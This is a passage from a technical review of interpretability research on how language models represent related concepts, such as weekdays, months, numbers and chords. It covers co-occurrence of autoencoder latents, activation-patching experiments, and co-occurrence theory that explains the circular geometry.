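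Decoder directions are still useful once firing has identified a group. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of plotting three latents. One rebuilt the hidden states from the group alone, as Engels and colleagues had done, and another used the activation values as coordinates, as Clarke and colleagues had done. The most faithful plots came from projecting the original hidden states onto the subspace spanned by the latents' decoder directions, which keeps information about position that the latents' activations lose.

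Bhalla and colleagues don't count how many of the groups the search finds are interpretable, so the successful examples don't show how often it works. They describe this kind of regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make it harder to see which latents fire together. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also note that the Ising step needs extra computation after training, and they prefer to learn the groups during training.

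A strong coupling also does not show that a group has a function. Xu tested this with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Xu used the same method of turning each head's activity into on-off values, fitting an Ising model and looking for groups, and then compared the damage from removing a group with the damage from removing random heads.

In two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the groups harmed predictions more than removing random heads did. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Its clustering matched known types of head about three standard deviations better than random splits of the data did, but removing the proposed group improved the model's predictions. Units can fire together because they receive the same input, even if they contribute little to the output.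 The group for scientific uncertainty hasn't been tested this way, because the interventions by Bhalla and colleagues cover only concepts they had already mapped.

### Do latents that fire together have similar directions?

Cosine similarity's failure in the nine-latent test seems to conflict with an earlier and much larger comparison. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied an autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 41 were active per token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two latents as occurring together if both fired anywhere in the same 256-token block.

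They grouped the latents using five scores: phi, Jaccard similarity and three related measures. The Dice coefficient is the number of blocks in which both latents fire, divided by the average of their individual totals. The overlap coefficient divides by the smaller total instead, so it equals the larger of the two conditional probabilities. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks in which the latents agree, including blocks where neither fires. It works poorly for rare latents, which agree in nearly every block because they seldom fire.

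With two groups, one contained latents for code and mathematics and the other contained latents for English text. With three groups, the English latents split into one set for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five scores.

Li and colleagues then checked whether these groups also occupied separate regions of the model's internal space. They compared the groups with ones based on cosine similarity, and they trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its decoder direction. Phi did best on both tests. Its groups matched the cosine-similarity groups 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

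These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the match is. With thousands of latents, even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from zero. The comparison also scores phi on how well it agrees with directions, which isn't the same as finding the most interpretable groups.

A latent that fires on a random 0.25% of tokens would appear in nearly half of all blocks, so two latents occurring in the same block is weak evidence of a specific connection between them. It mostly reflects a shared topic. For example, latents for Monday and Tuesday can easily occur in the same block, although they shouldn't fire on the same token. Li and colleagues therefore show that latents for similar kinds of text tend to have similar directions, while Bhalla and colleagues ask whether direction can pick out the few latents that represent one concept.

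Latents with more similar directions had higher phi coefficients, but this relation was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. Many latents in early layers respond to a single token, so the latents for two spellings of a word could have similar directions even if the spellings don't appear in the same documents.

Cosine similarity works at a fine scale for the weekday circles, because the days share a direction and Engels and colleagues searched by following chains of similar latents.

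If we keep only Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the earlier cone with one latent per day, their cosine similarities are 0.59, 0.59 and 0.37, compared with 0.87 for neighbouring days, so the group is much less distinct. Without the shared direction, the similarities would be −0.22, −0.22 and −0.90, and no links would remain. A test with three latents per concept omits much of the chain of similar latents that clustering could follow in the whole autoencoder. The Llama 3.1 8B result therefore shows that pairs of related latents can have dissimilar directions, but not that cosine clustering must fail on the full set.

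Combining cosine and Jaccard similarity, as Engels and colleagues suggested, would still miss latents that exclude each other and have dissimilar directions, and would keep the false links from both scores.

### Dependence among three latents

Some groups are invisible to every score based on the joint firing of pairs. Suppose A and B each fire half the time, independently, and C fires when exactly one of them does. Logicians call this relation exclusive or, or XOR. Four patterns occur, each a quarter of the time:

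| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off |
| On | Off | On |
| Off | On | On |
| On | On | Off |

Any two of these latents are independent. A and C, for example, fire together a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. Phi and pointwise mutual information are zero for every pair, and each conditional probability equals the ordinary firing rate, even though any two latents determine the third.

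The Ising model misses the relation too, because it has terms only for single latents and pairs. Its couplings and fields would all be zero, so it would give each of the eight possible patterns a probability of one eighth, even though four of them never occur.

Latents rarely fire half the time, and a sparse version of XOR is easier to detect. If A and B each fire independently on 5% of tokens, and C fires when exactly one of them does, then C fires on 9.5% of tokens, and A and C fire together ten times as often as expected by chance. But sparse latents can have other hidden relations. Suppose A, B and C instead each fire on 100 of 1,000 tokens, and all three fire together on 10, with no other joint firings. Each pair fires together on 10 tokens, as expected under independence, so every pairwise score again shows no dependence. Yet C always fires when A and B both do, compared with 10% of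 the time overall.

Cosine similarities don't have quite the same limit, because a full table of them determines how all the directions are arranged relative to one another. A search that fits subspaces to many directions at once, as in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, can use this information. Pairwise firing statistics don't determine how a whole group of features fires together, because different joint distributions can have the same pairwise distributions.

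It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Bhalla and colleagues cite a 2006 study of biological neurons in which pairwise interactions accounted for most of the correlation within groups, but latents may behave differently. Checking every triple is impractical, since 32,768 latents form nearly 6 trillion of them. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that learns such interactions during training, using a decoder with terms for combinations of two and three latents. The strength of these interactions didn't simply follow how often the latents fired together, and in some three-way terms, the third latent clarified what the other two meant in context.

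## Do models compute with these subspaces?

A subspace can be interpretable even if the model doesn't use it to compute its answers. GPT-2, for instance, has circles for weekdays and months but can't do simple calendar arithmetic. To test whether a model uses a subspace, researchers change the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. These experiments show that a day's position in a plane can determine which day a model reasons about, and that models use circles to add numbers. But at least one model doesn't add days or months by moving around the calendar circle.

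### Activation patching

Researchers usually test whether a model computes with a subspace by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Friday is", and save the hidden state for "Friday" at some layer. They then rerun the first prompt with that state in place of the one for "Monday". If the answer changes from "Wednesday" to "Sunday", the later layers took the day from the inserted state. Researchers can also replace only the part of the state that lies in a particular subspace.

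Researchers usually report results in logits, the scores that a model computes for possible next tokens and then converts to probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Engels and colleagues subtract the logit of the new day's answer from the logit of the original answer, so a lower number means a more successful intervention. A negative number means the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one.

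### Weekday and month sums

Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts of the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of day and duration from one to seven days. They wrote another 144 prompts covering every combination of month and duration from one to twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the valid options.

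| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing, so a model can have a calendar circle without being able to calculate with it. In 30 of Mistral's 37 errors, the answer is exactly one day or month too early, as if it had counted the starting day or month as the first. Neither of the larger models could solve the same problems written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

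### Replacing a day on the circle

Engels and colleagues next tested whether a circle alone could tell the model which day to start from. At each layer, they collected the hidden states for the day token and reduced them to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map, called a circular probe, from these five numbers to the day's ideal place on a circle:

circle(a) = ( cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7) )

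Here a is 0 for Monday and 6 for Sunday. For months, 12 replaces 7. To change the day to a′, they built a new hidden state:

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( circle(a′) − PWx̄ )

In this formula, x̄ is the average state over all the prompts, W reduces a state to the five components, and P is the probe. P⁺ and Wᵀ turn a position on the circle back into a full hidden state. The result is the average state with its position on the circle set to the ideal one for the new day, and it contains nothing from an actual run on that day.

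In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a run on the new day, especially for weekdays. The effect drops off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. Changing the state of the day's own token after that has little effect.

Intervening on the circle usually also worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The circle's plane lies within those five components, so it can't contain more information than they do. The advantage more likely comes from averaging. A hidden state may record the day in several places, and any left unchanged will interfere with the new day. When Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle, they averaged out everything else to remove these other copies.

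The experiment therefore shows that the plane is sufficient to supply the day when no other part of the state does, but not how much the models rely on the plane in an ordinary run. The test is also easier to pass than the researchers' own definition of a representation space, which requires the answer to follow the subspace while the rest of the state stays unchanged. Removing the plane and keeping everything else would test whether the plane is necessary.

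### The plane found by clustering

Engels and colleagues fitted the circular probe to the same prompts they tested it on. The weekday plane they found by clustering latents in layer 8 of Mistral 7B allows a more independent test, because the latents came from training on general text. They fitted a second probe within this plane and repeated the weekday interventions. They also applied both layer 8 probes, unchanged, at neighbouring layers.

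| Layer where the state was changed | Average logit difference, probe on five components | Average logit difference, probe in the clustering plane |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.58 | −2.01 |
| 6 | 0.029 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 means the new answer was typically about 13 times as likely as the original, and −2.01 means about 7 times as likely. The plane from clustering was therefore slightly worse at layer 8, but it worked at layer 6, where the other probe had no useful effect.

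Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a "more 'true'" feature, or at least a more robust one. A probe fitted to 49 similar prompts can easily pick up details specific to one layer, while an autoencoder trained on a billion tokens is less likely to. This is good evidence that clustering found something the model can use, although it comes from one plane in one model.

### A ring or seven points?

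All these interventions move the state to one of seven positions, or one of twelve for months. They would work equally well if the plane contained separate points with nothing meaningful between them, so they don't show that the model uses a continuous circle.

Engels and colleagues also tried positions off the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they moved the state across a grid of 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model ranked first. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. But seven separate directions in a plane would give the same result if the model chose the closest one.

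Their test with "very early" and "very late" is more relevant. The points shifted towards the neighbouring day, but the researchers only plotted hidden states at layer 30 of 32 and didn't test whether the shift affected anything the model did.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences like "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. Early times moved the state towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so if the angle recorded the time continuously, a time near midnight should shift the state by nearly 26 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the state by about as much as the times did.

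The researchers then moved the state for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the state equally far along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama 3.1 8B therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between weekdays.

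Other steering experiments provide weak evidence for a continuous shape. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states in small steps between the averages for different values of a concept, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. But a network's output is a continuous function of its hidden state, so moving gradually between any two states will change the output without a break, even if the states in between never occur in practice.

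*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two routes between days that aren't adjacent, such as Tuesday and Friday. One follows a curve fitted through the average states for all seven days, and the other is a straight line. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line.

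The curve should succeed, since it passes through the average state for every day on the way. On a flat circle where only the angle matters, a straight line from Tuesday to Friday also crosses the directions of Wednesday and Thursday, so the answers should still appear in order. That they jump instead suggests either that distance from the centre also matters or that the seven averages don't lie in a single plane at that layer. In the second case, the averages would resemble the loop through seven dimensions that is compatible with the theory of one-dimensional features, which Peng and colleagues defend.

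Gupta and colleagues found that the smoothness also depends on which layer is steered. At layer 28, near the output, moving around the fitted ring changed the answers fairly smoothly. At layer 2, the answers changed more like a series of steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day, that extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

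Sentences expressing uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between the spokes either. When a prompt said something happened "sometimes" on one day and "sometimes" on another, the state usually stayed near one day's spoke but moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre. This fits Olah's view that distance from the centre represents intensity. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together and left their arrangement largely intact.

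These results favour seven points in calendar order over a continuous ring. Under the strict definition, seven such points would make the week reducible. The sensitivity measurements are the weakest evidence. The logits for the names of days account for much but not all of the pattern, and researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies states that occur in normal use. Weekdays are also discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently.

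### Adding on circles

A model could do arithmetic with seven or twelve points on a circle by adding their angles. If each month is 30 degrees, August is at 240 degrees and a duration of six months is 180 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, or February. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm, and small networks trained only on modular addition can learn it.

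Engels and colleagues suspected that language models might do something similar. They took Mistral's layer 25 hidden states on the last token of the weekday prompts and subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day and the duration separately. The remainder formed a clear circle of answers. However, the model could store its answer in such a circle regardless of how it computed that answer.

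Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described each number a by nine coordinates:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first coordinate is a line and each pair is a circle, so together they form a kind of helix. On the circle for T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same point on the circle as 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 6 + 8 = 14.

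The researchers patched GPT-J's hidden state for one of the numbers with a state rebuilt from its helix. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer compared with a run on a different number, so here higher is better:

| State used as the replacement | Largest gain at any layer |
|---|---|
| The entire hidden state | 8.34 |
| Helix (nine coordinates) | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
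| PCA | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect of the entire state and did better than PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the helix is necessary for addition, a test that is missing for the weekday plane. Removing the helix dimensions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the entire state.

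GPT-J's mistakes support the same account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. An error of 10 doesn't change a number's position on the circles for 2, 5 and 10.

The helix only partly explains how models represent numbers. It did worse than PCA for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving equations of the form x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced where GPT-J turns the two input helices into a helix for the sum, but couldn't isolate the calculation. Their evidence for a sum helix was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J.

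### How Llama 3.1 8B adds months

A model could solve calendar problems with the Clock algorithm or with ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, the Clock algorithm rotates the circle of months and gets February directly, while ordinary addition first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition.

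They first located the step at which the model combines its inputs. For months, weekdays and hours, they could change the starting point or the duration with over 95% success just before the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 18, the part of the layer that processes each token's state separately. Just after the MLP, changes to the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, which suggests that the model had already used this information.

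A further experiment patched states between different kinds of prompt. Inserting the relevant part of the state for "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". On questions about months, this kind of intervention succeeded about as often as the model answered comparable questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, inserting the state for "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were too high by 100, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

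When Feucht and colleagues moved the model's states from month questions into addition prompts, the answers distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. A model using only the circle of months would represent the two sums identically. When the model had answered the month question incorrectly, the patched state still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

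Feucht and colleagues found the calendar circle at every layer on the token that names the day or month, but it was also missing where the calculation takes place. On the last token, where the model combines its inputs, they could reliably recover a circle of answers only in layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was present by layer 18. At layer 18, they instead found number circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like those in the helix.

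Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP at layer 18, do most of the addition. Each is associated with one period and writes to the plane of that period's circle. Removing all 28 reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

These findings don't contradict the patching results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day or month from which a model starts. The model could use the position on the calendar circle as a label, which it converts to a number before adding. The circle would then affect the answer even if the model does the arithmetic elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward steps in Llama 3.1 8B, so Mistral 7B might work differently. They also didn't investigate how the model converts a sum back to a month.

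### Can the number circles explain the answers?

The number circles affect the model's answers, but they aren't all the model uses. Feucht and colleagues had to insert values ten times as large as the model's own to control its answers through these circles. They note that other parts of the computation may have counteracted the change.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the same circles by training. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 36.3% of their 1,074 month questions correctly, because many involved long durations. They added a small set of weights and trained them only to move the starting month and duration closer to their ideal places on the number circles. Although this training never used the model's answers, accuracy rose to 73.3%. Training on the correct answers instead raised it to 71.9%.

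This evidence for the circles is weaker than it looks. In a second experiment, Todd and colleagues copied the improved positions on the circles into the original model and left the rest of its state unchanged. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size did no worse. When they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, they recovered most of the gain. Training the circles had therefore also changed something outside them, and the improvement depended on that change.

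### Counting the characters in a line

Calendar concepts have few values, so it is hard to tell whether those values lie on a curve or are only separate points. The character count of a line of text can take many more values. A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to predict where each line ends, even though it receives tokens instead of visible characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this.

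The researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Removing the curve's main dimensions from one early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, the researchers also removed a random subspace of the same size.

The researchers also changed the model's character count directly. One test prompt has lines of at most 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum". With a space, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. They replaced the average state for the current count with the average for another count, only in the six dimensions of the curve, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. This was enough to change whether the model broke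 the line.

This is better evidence for a curve than the weekday swaps, because a whole range of counts changed one decision. But the counts change in steps of whole characters, and the study also describes the same representation as ten overlapping latents. Todd and colleagues found that training can improve a similar representation in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the character counts closer to an ideal helix reduced the average line-break error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training on the correct line breaks reduced it further, to 4.6.

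### Do groups of latents work better than single ones?

Most of these experiments change a plane or curve that researchers fitted directly to hidden states, without using latents. If groups of dependent latents are the right units, changing a group should control the model better than changing any single latent in it.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that a latent covering one part of a curve has a fixed direction, so increasing it pushes the hidden state off the curve. Several latents together could move the state along the curve. They suggest that this is why steering with single latents is often ineffective, but their own steering moves between averages of hidden states, so it doesn't test that explanation.

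The country swaps by Deng and colleagues show that groups of latents that fire together can control an answer. But a high success rate for groups doesn't measure how well the strongest latent in each group would have done alone. The weekday plane in Mistral 7B also came from a group of latents, but Engels and colleagues compared it with a fitted probe, not with a single latent.

It is still unclear whether amplifying a group of latents works better than amplifying a single one. A fair comparison would need to hold the total change to the hidden state constant, because amplifying ten latents usually changes the state more than amplifying one. It would also need intermediate targets, such as "most of", that a single latent may be unable to produce.

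## Why do dependent words end up on circles and curves?

Calendar circles appear in GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. These models differ in size, design and training, but all learned from human text, in which "January" occurs near "February" more often than near "August". Recent theory shows that this kind of dependence can place words on a circle if its strength depends only on the time between them. But when a task requires a circle, networks can also learn one from inputs that have no such dependence.

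### Interference as noise

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The output for another feature j should be zero, but it is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ), where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two features' directions. Training penalises the square of this error. A negative overlap wᵢ·wⱼ adds no error because ReLU removes it, and a negative offset bⱼ can remove a small positive overlap. Training therefore pushes directions apart, which explains why five features form a pentagon but not why Tuesday would be next to Wednesday.

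Elhage and colleagues also studied features that always switch on together. When they stored two sets of ten such features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, and the overlaps were between directions from different sets. With less room, a network can merge two linked features a and b into their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discard the difference. In a test with three linked pairs in two dimensions, all six directions stayed separate when the features were active less than about 5% of the time. As the features became active more often, the pairs merged one after another, and all three had merged by about 25%.

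The links in these experiments are all-or-nothing, and each feature has the same relation to every other member of its set. The dependence between months is graded, so the toy networks don't show what geometry it produces.

### From word counts to coordinates

The clearest answer comes from word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use models of this kind because a formula gives the result of their training. It starts from a table with a score for every pair of words:

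Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together within a window of 16 words, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The score M is close to pointwise mutual information measured with natural logarithms. For example, a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts has a score of 0.67 and a pointwise mutual information of 0.69. But M always lies between −2 and 2, so a pair that never occurs together has a finite score, while its pointwise mutual information is minus infinity.

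An embedding with d dimensions uses the table's d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one for each word, with this property: if we replace each word's weight with the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by its word's score with the word we are updating, we get the same list times a constant, the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate on each eigenvector is its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue is negative and there are enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors equals their score in the table, so the arrangement of the months depends only on the scores between months.

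Karkada and colleagues calculated these scores from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The score for two months depended almost entirely on the number of months between them. They call this property translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the score unchanged.

### Seven weekdays

To see why this symmetry produces a circle, suppose each day of the week scores 1 with itself, 0.6 with the days next to it, 0.3 with days two away and 0.2 with days three away.

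If every day has the same weight, each new weight is 1 + 2(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 3.2 times the old one. Equal weights are therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.2. This eigenvector represents what the days have in common, and centring the points, as PCA does, removes it.

Now place the days around a circle at angles θ that are 51.4 degrees apart, and give each day the weight cos θ. The days k steps before and after it have weights that add up to a multiple of its own:

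cos(θ − 51.4°k) + cos(θ + 51.4°k) = 2 cos(51.4°k) · cos θ

Every contribution to the new weight is thus a multiple of cos θ, and the total is

[1 + 2(0.6 cos 51.4° + 0.3 cos 102.9° + 0.2 cos 154.3°)] · cos θ ≈ 1.25 cos θ

The same calculation works for sin θ, and for waves that go through two or three cycles per week:

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|
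| 0 | 3.20 | removed |
| 1 | 1.25, twice | 66% |
| 2 | 0.44, twice | 23% |
| 3 | 0.20, twice | 11% |

The first two principal components are therefore the cosine and sine of a day's angle, scaled by the same constant. Plotting one against the other puts the seven days in calendar order on a circle, and together they account for about two thirds of the variance. The slowest wave is the strongest because neighbouring days have similar weights on it, so their contributions add up, while on faster waves they partly cancel.

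The days form a circle only because their dependence weakens with their distance apart in the week. If every pair of different days had the same score of 0.3, the six remaining eigenvalues would all be 0.7, and no plane would stand out. Jake Mendel had argued that the theory of superposition lacked a reason for the order of the days, and this weakening supplies one.

The circle's 66% share also depends on each day's score with itself. Changing this score adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change the waves or their order. But raising it from 1 to 1.5, for instance, would lower the circle's share to 52%. In the Wikipedia data, only the months' scores with themselves didn't fit a smooth curve.

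### Ripples and open sequences

The points lie on a circle when we look at only the first two components, but the later components contain faster waves. For the months of the year, the third component rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Researchers had seen such ripples in language models before anyone could explain them.

Karkada and colleagues found that the scores fall off roughly exponentially with distance. If many evenly spaced words share a cycle, the variance of the wave with n cycles is then proportional to

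1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly the scores fall off. However large σ is, the first circle can't hold more than about 61% of the variance, so ripples are a regular part of the shape. In one test, the researchers treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 dates traced the curves that the theory predicts for various pairs of components.

Years don't repeat, so their sequence has two ends. The waves still appear, but the sequence no longer contains a whole number of cycles. The first wave separates early years from late ones, and the second separates the middle years from both ends. Together they form an open arc. The arc for the years from 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia discusses those years so much that their scores depend on more than distance.

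The same theory explains why a linear probe can recover a year, or a city's latitude and longitude, from a model's hidden states. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of components for a sequence, and to the square root of that number for a map. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many components for years and four times as many for places.

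### Removing every pair of months

The circle of months does not come only from months occurring near other months. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts, and then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them were close to the original scores.

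Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January can therefore end up close together because they keep similar company, even if they never meet. In the researchers' model, each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and the probability of two words occurring together is

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

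where K depends only on the time between them. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while removing the months' scores changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, the change hardly affects the strongest eigenvectors. The limited number of dimensions matters too, because an embedding with room for every eigenvector could reproduce the zeros.

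Karkada and colleagues tested this by building embeddings for the months and a few helper words, again without any scores between months. Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers chose the seasonal words for their strong connection to particular months, so the result shows that such words can produce the circle. This is enough to support the argument that the circle of months is a by-product of how a much larger vocabulary varies over the year.

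### Do language models match the theory?

There is no proof that the theory applies to language models, because they don't factorise a table of word pairs. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed the predicted ring and the years the predicted curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as expected if scores depend on distance. The leading components from EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors, showed the same pattern.

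Most of these comparisons are visual. The theory also predicts the relative sizes of the components better than their absolute sizes, because the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while the simple version of the theory assumes there are no negative ones. Some of the geometry in Gemma comes from its tokenizer, which splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states. For U.S. states, the researchers left out the first component because it mainly picked out names with two tokens, such as "New York".

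*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the theory from cycles to categories. It uses WordNet, a database of "is a" relations in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in this tree co-occur more often, and the average score again falls roughly exponentially with distance. The theory then predicts components that split the tree from coarse to fine, separating plants from animals first, and birds from fish or flowers from trees later. Across many small trees, both word embeddings and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens matched this prediction much better than shuffled labels did.

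Park and colleagues had earlier proposed a functional explanation. Changing "bird" to "fish" should not affect whether something is an animal, so a model should represent what distinguishes birds from other animals at right angles to what makes them animals. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in embeddings calculated from their fitted scores alone, with no functional requirement. They conclude that function doesn't drive this organisation, but their result supports only the weaker claim that function isn't needed to explain it. The test is also easy for the theory to pass, since Gemma has one output vector per token, just as a word embedding has one vector per word.

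### Chords and stars

Sliding along a calendar is one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves a general version for any group, meaning a set of transformations that we can combine and undo. If the transformations leave all the scores between words in a family unchanged, the group determines which wave-like patterns can make up the embedding, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is. For calendar shifts, the patterns are sines and cosines.

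The second example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Here the transformations are transposition, which moves every note by the same amount, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. Averaging all the scores that should be equal under these symmetries reduced 300 numbers to 19. The averages still accounted for 82% of the variation in the scores, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The theory predicts that major and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles, in the order known as the circle of fifths. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.98. The same structure appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

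The third example builds on Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the embedding should consist of spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. The three simplest harmonics are an object's coordinates and form a globe, while the rest oscillate more across the sphere. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly the simplest harmonics and the next four were mostly the next simplest. Four other models out of the seven examined had the same order.

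The evidence that this sphere comes from text is weaker. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the scores between these objects were unrelated to their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues therefore examined 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated with closeness in the sky. In these books, the average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 in Mistral Large 2. But selecting books for this correlation makes a sphere more likely to appear. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much similar text would be enough to match the model, an amount its training data could plausibly contain. Mistral Large 2 could also have learned the positions from explicit coordinates, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from learning them through co-occurrence.

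### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues approached the problem from superposition. Their autoencoder for 10,000 common words works like the toy networks, with each input covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. The output for word i is

ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and the sum covers all the other words. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, this sum was mostly noise. When words depend on each other, it can carry information about word i, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference.

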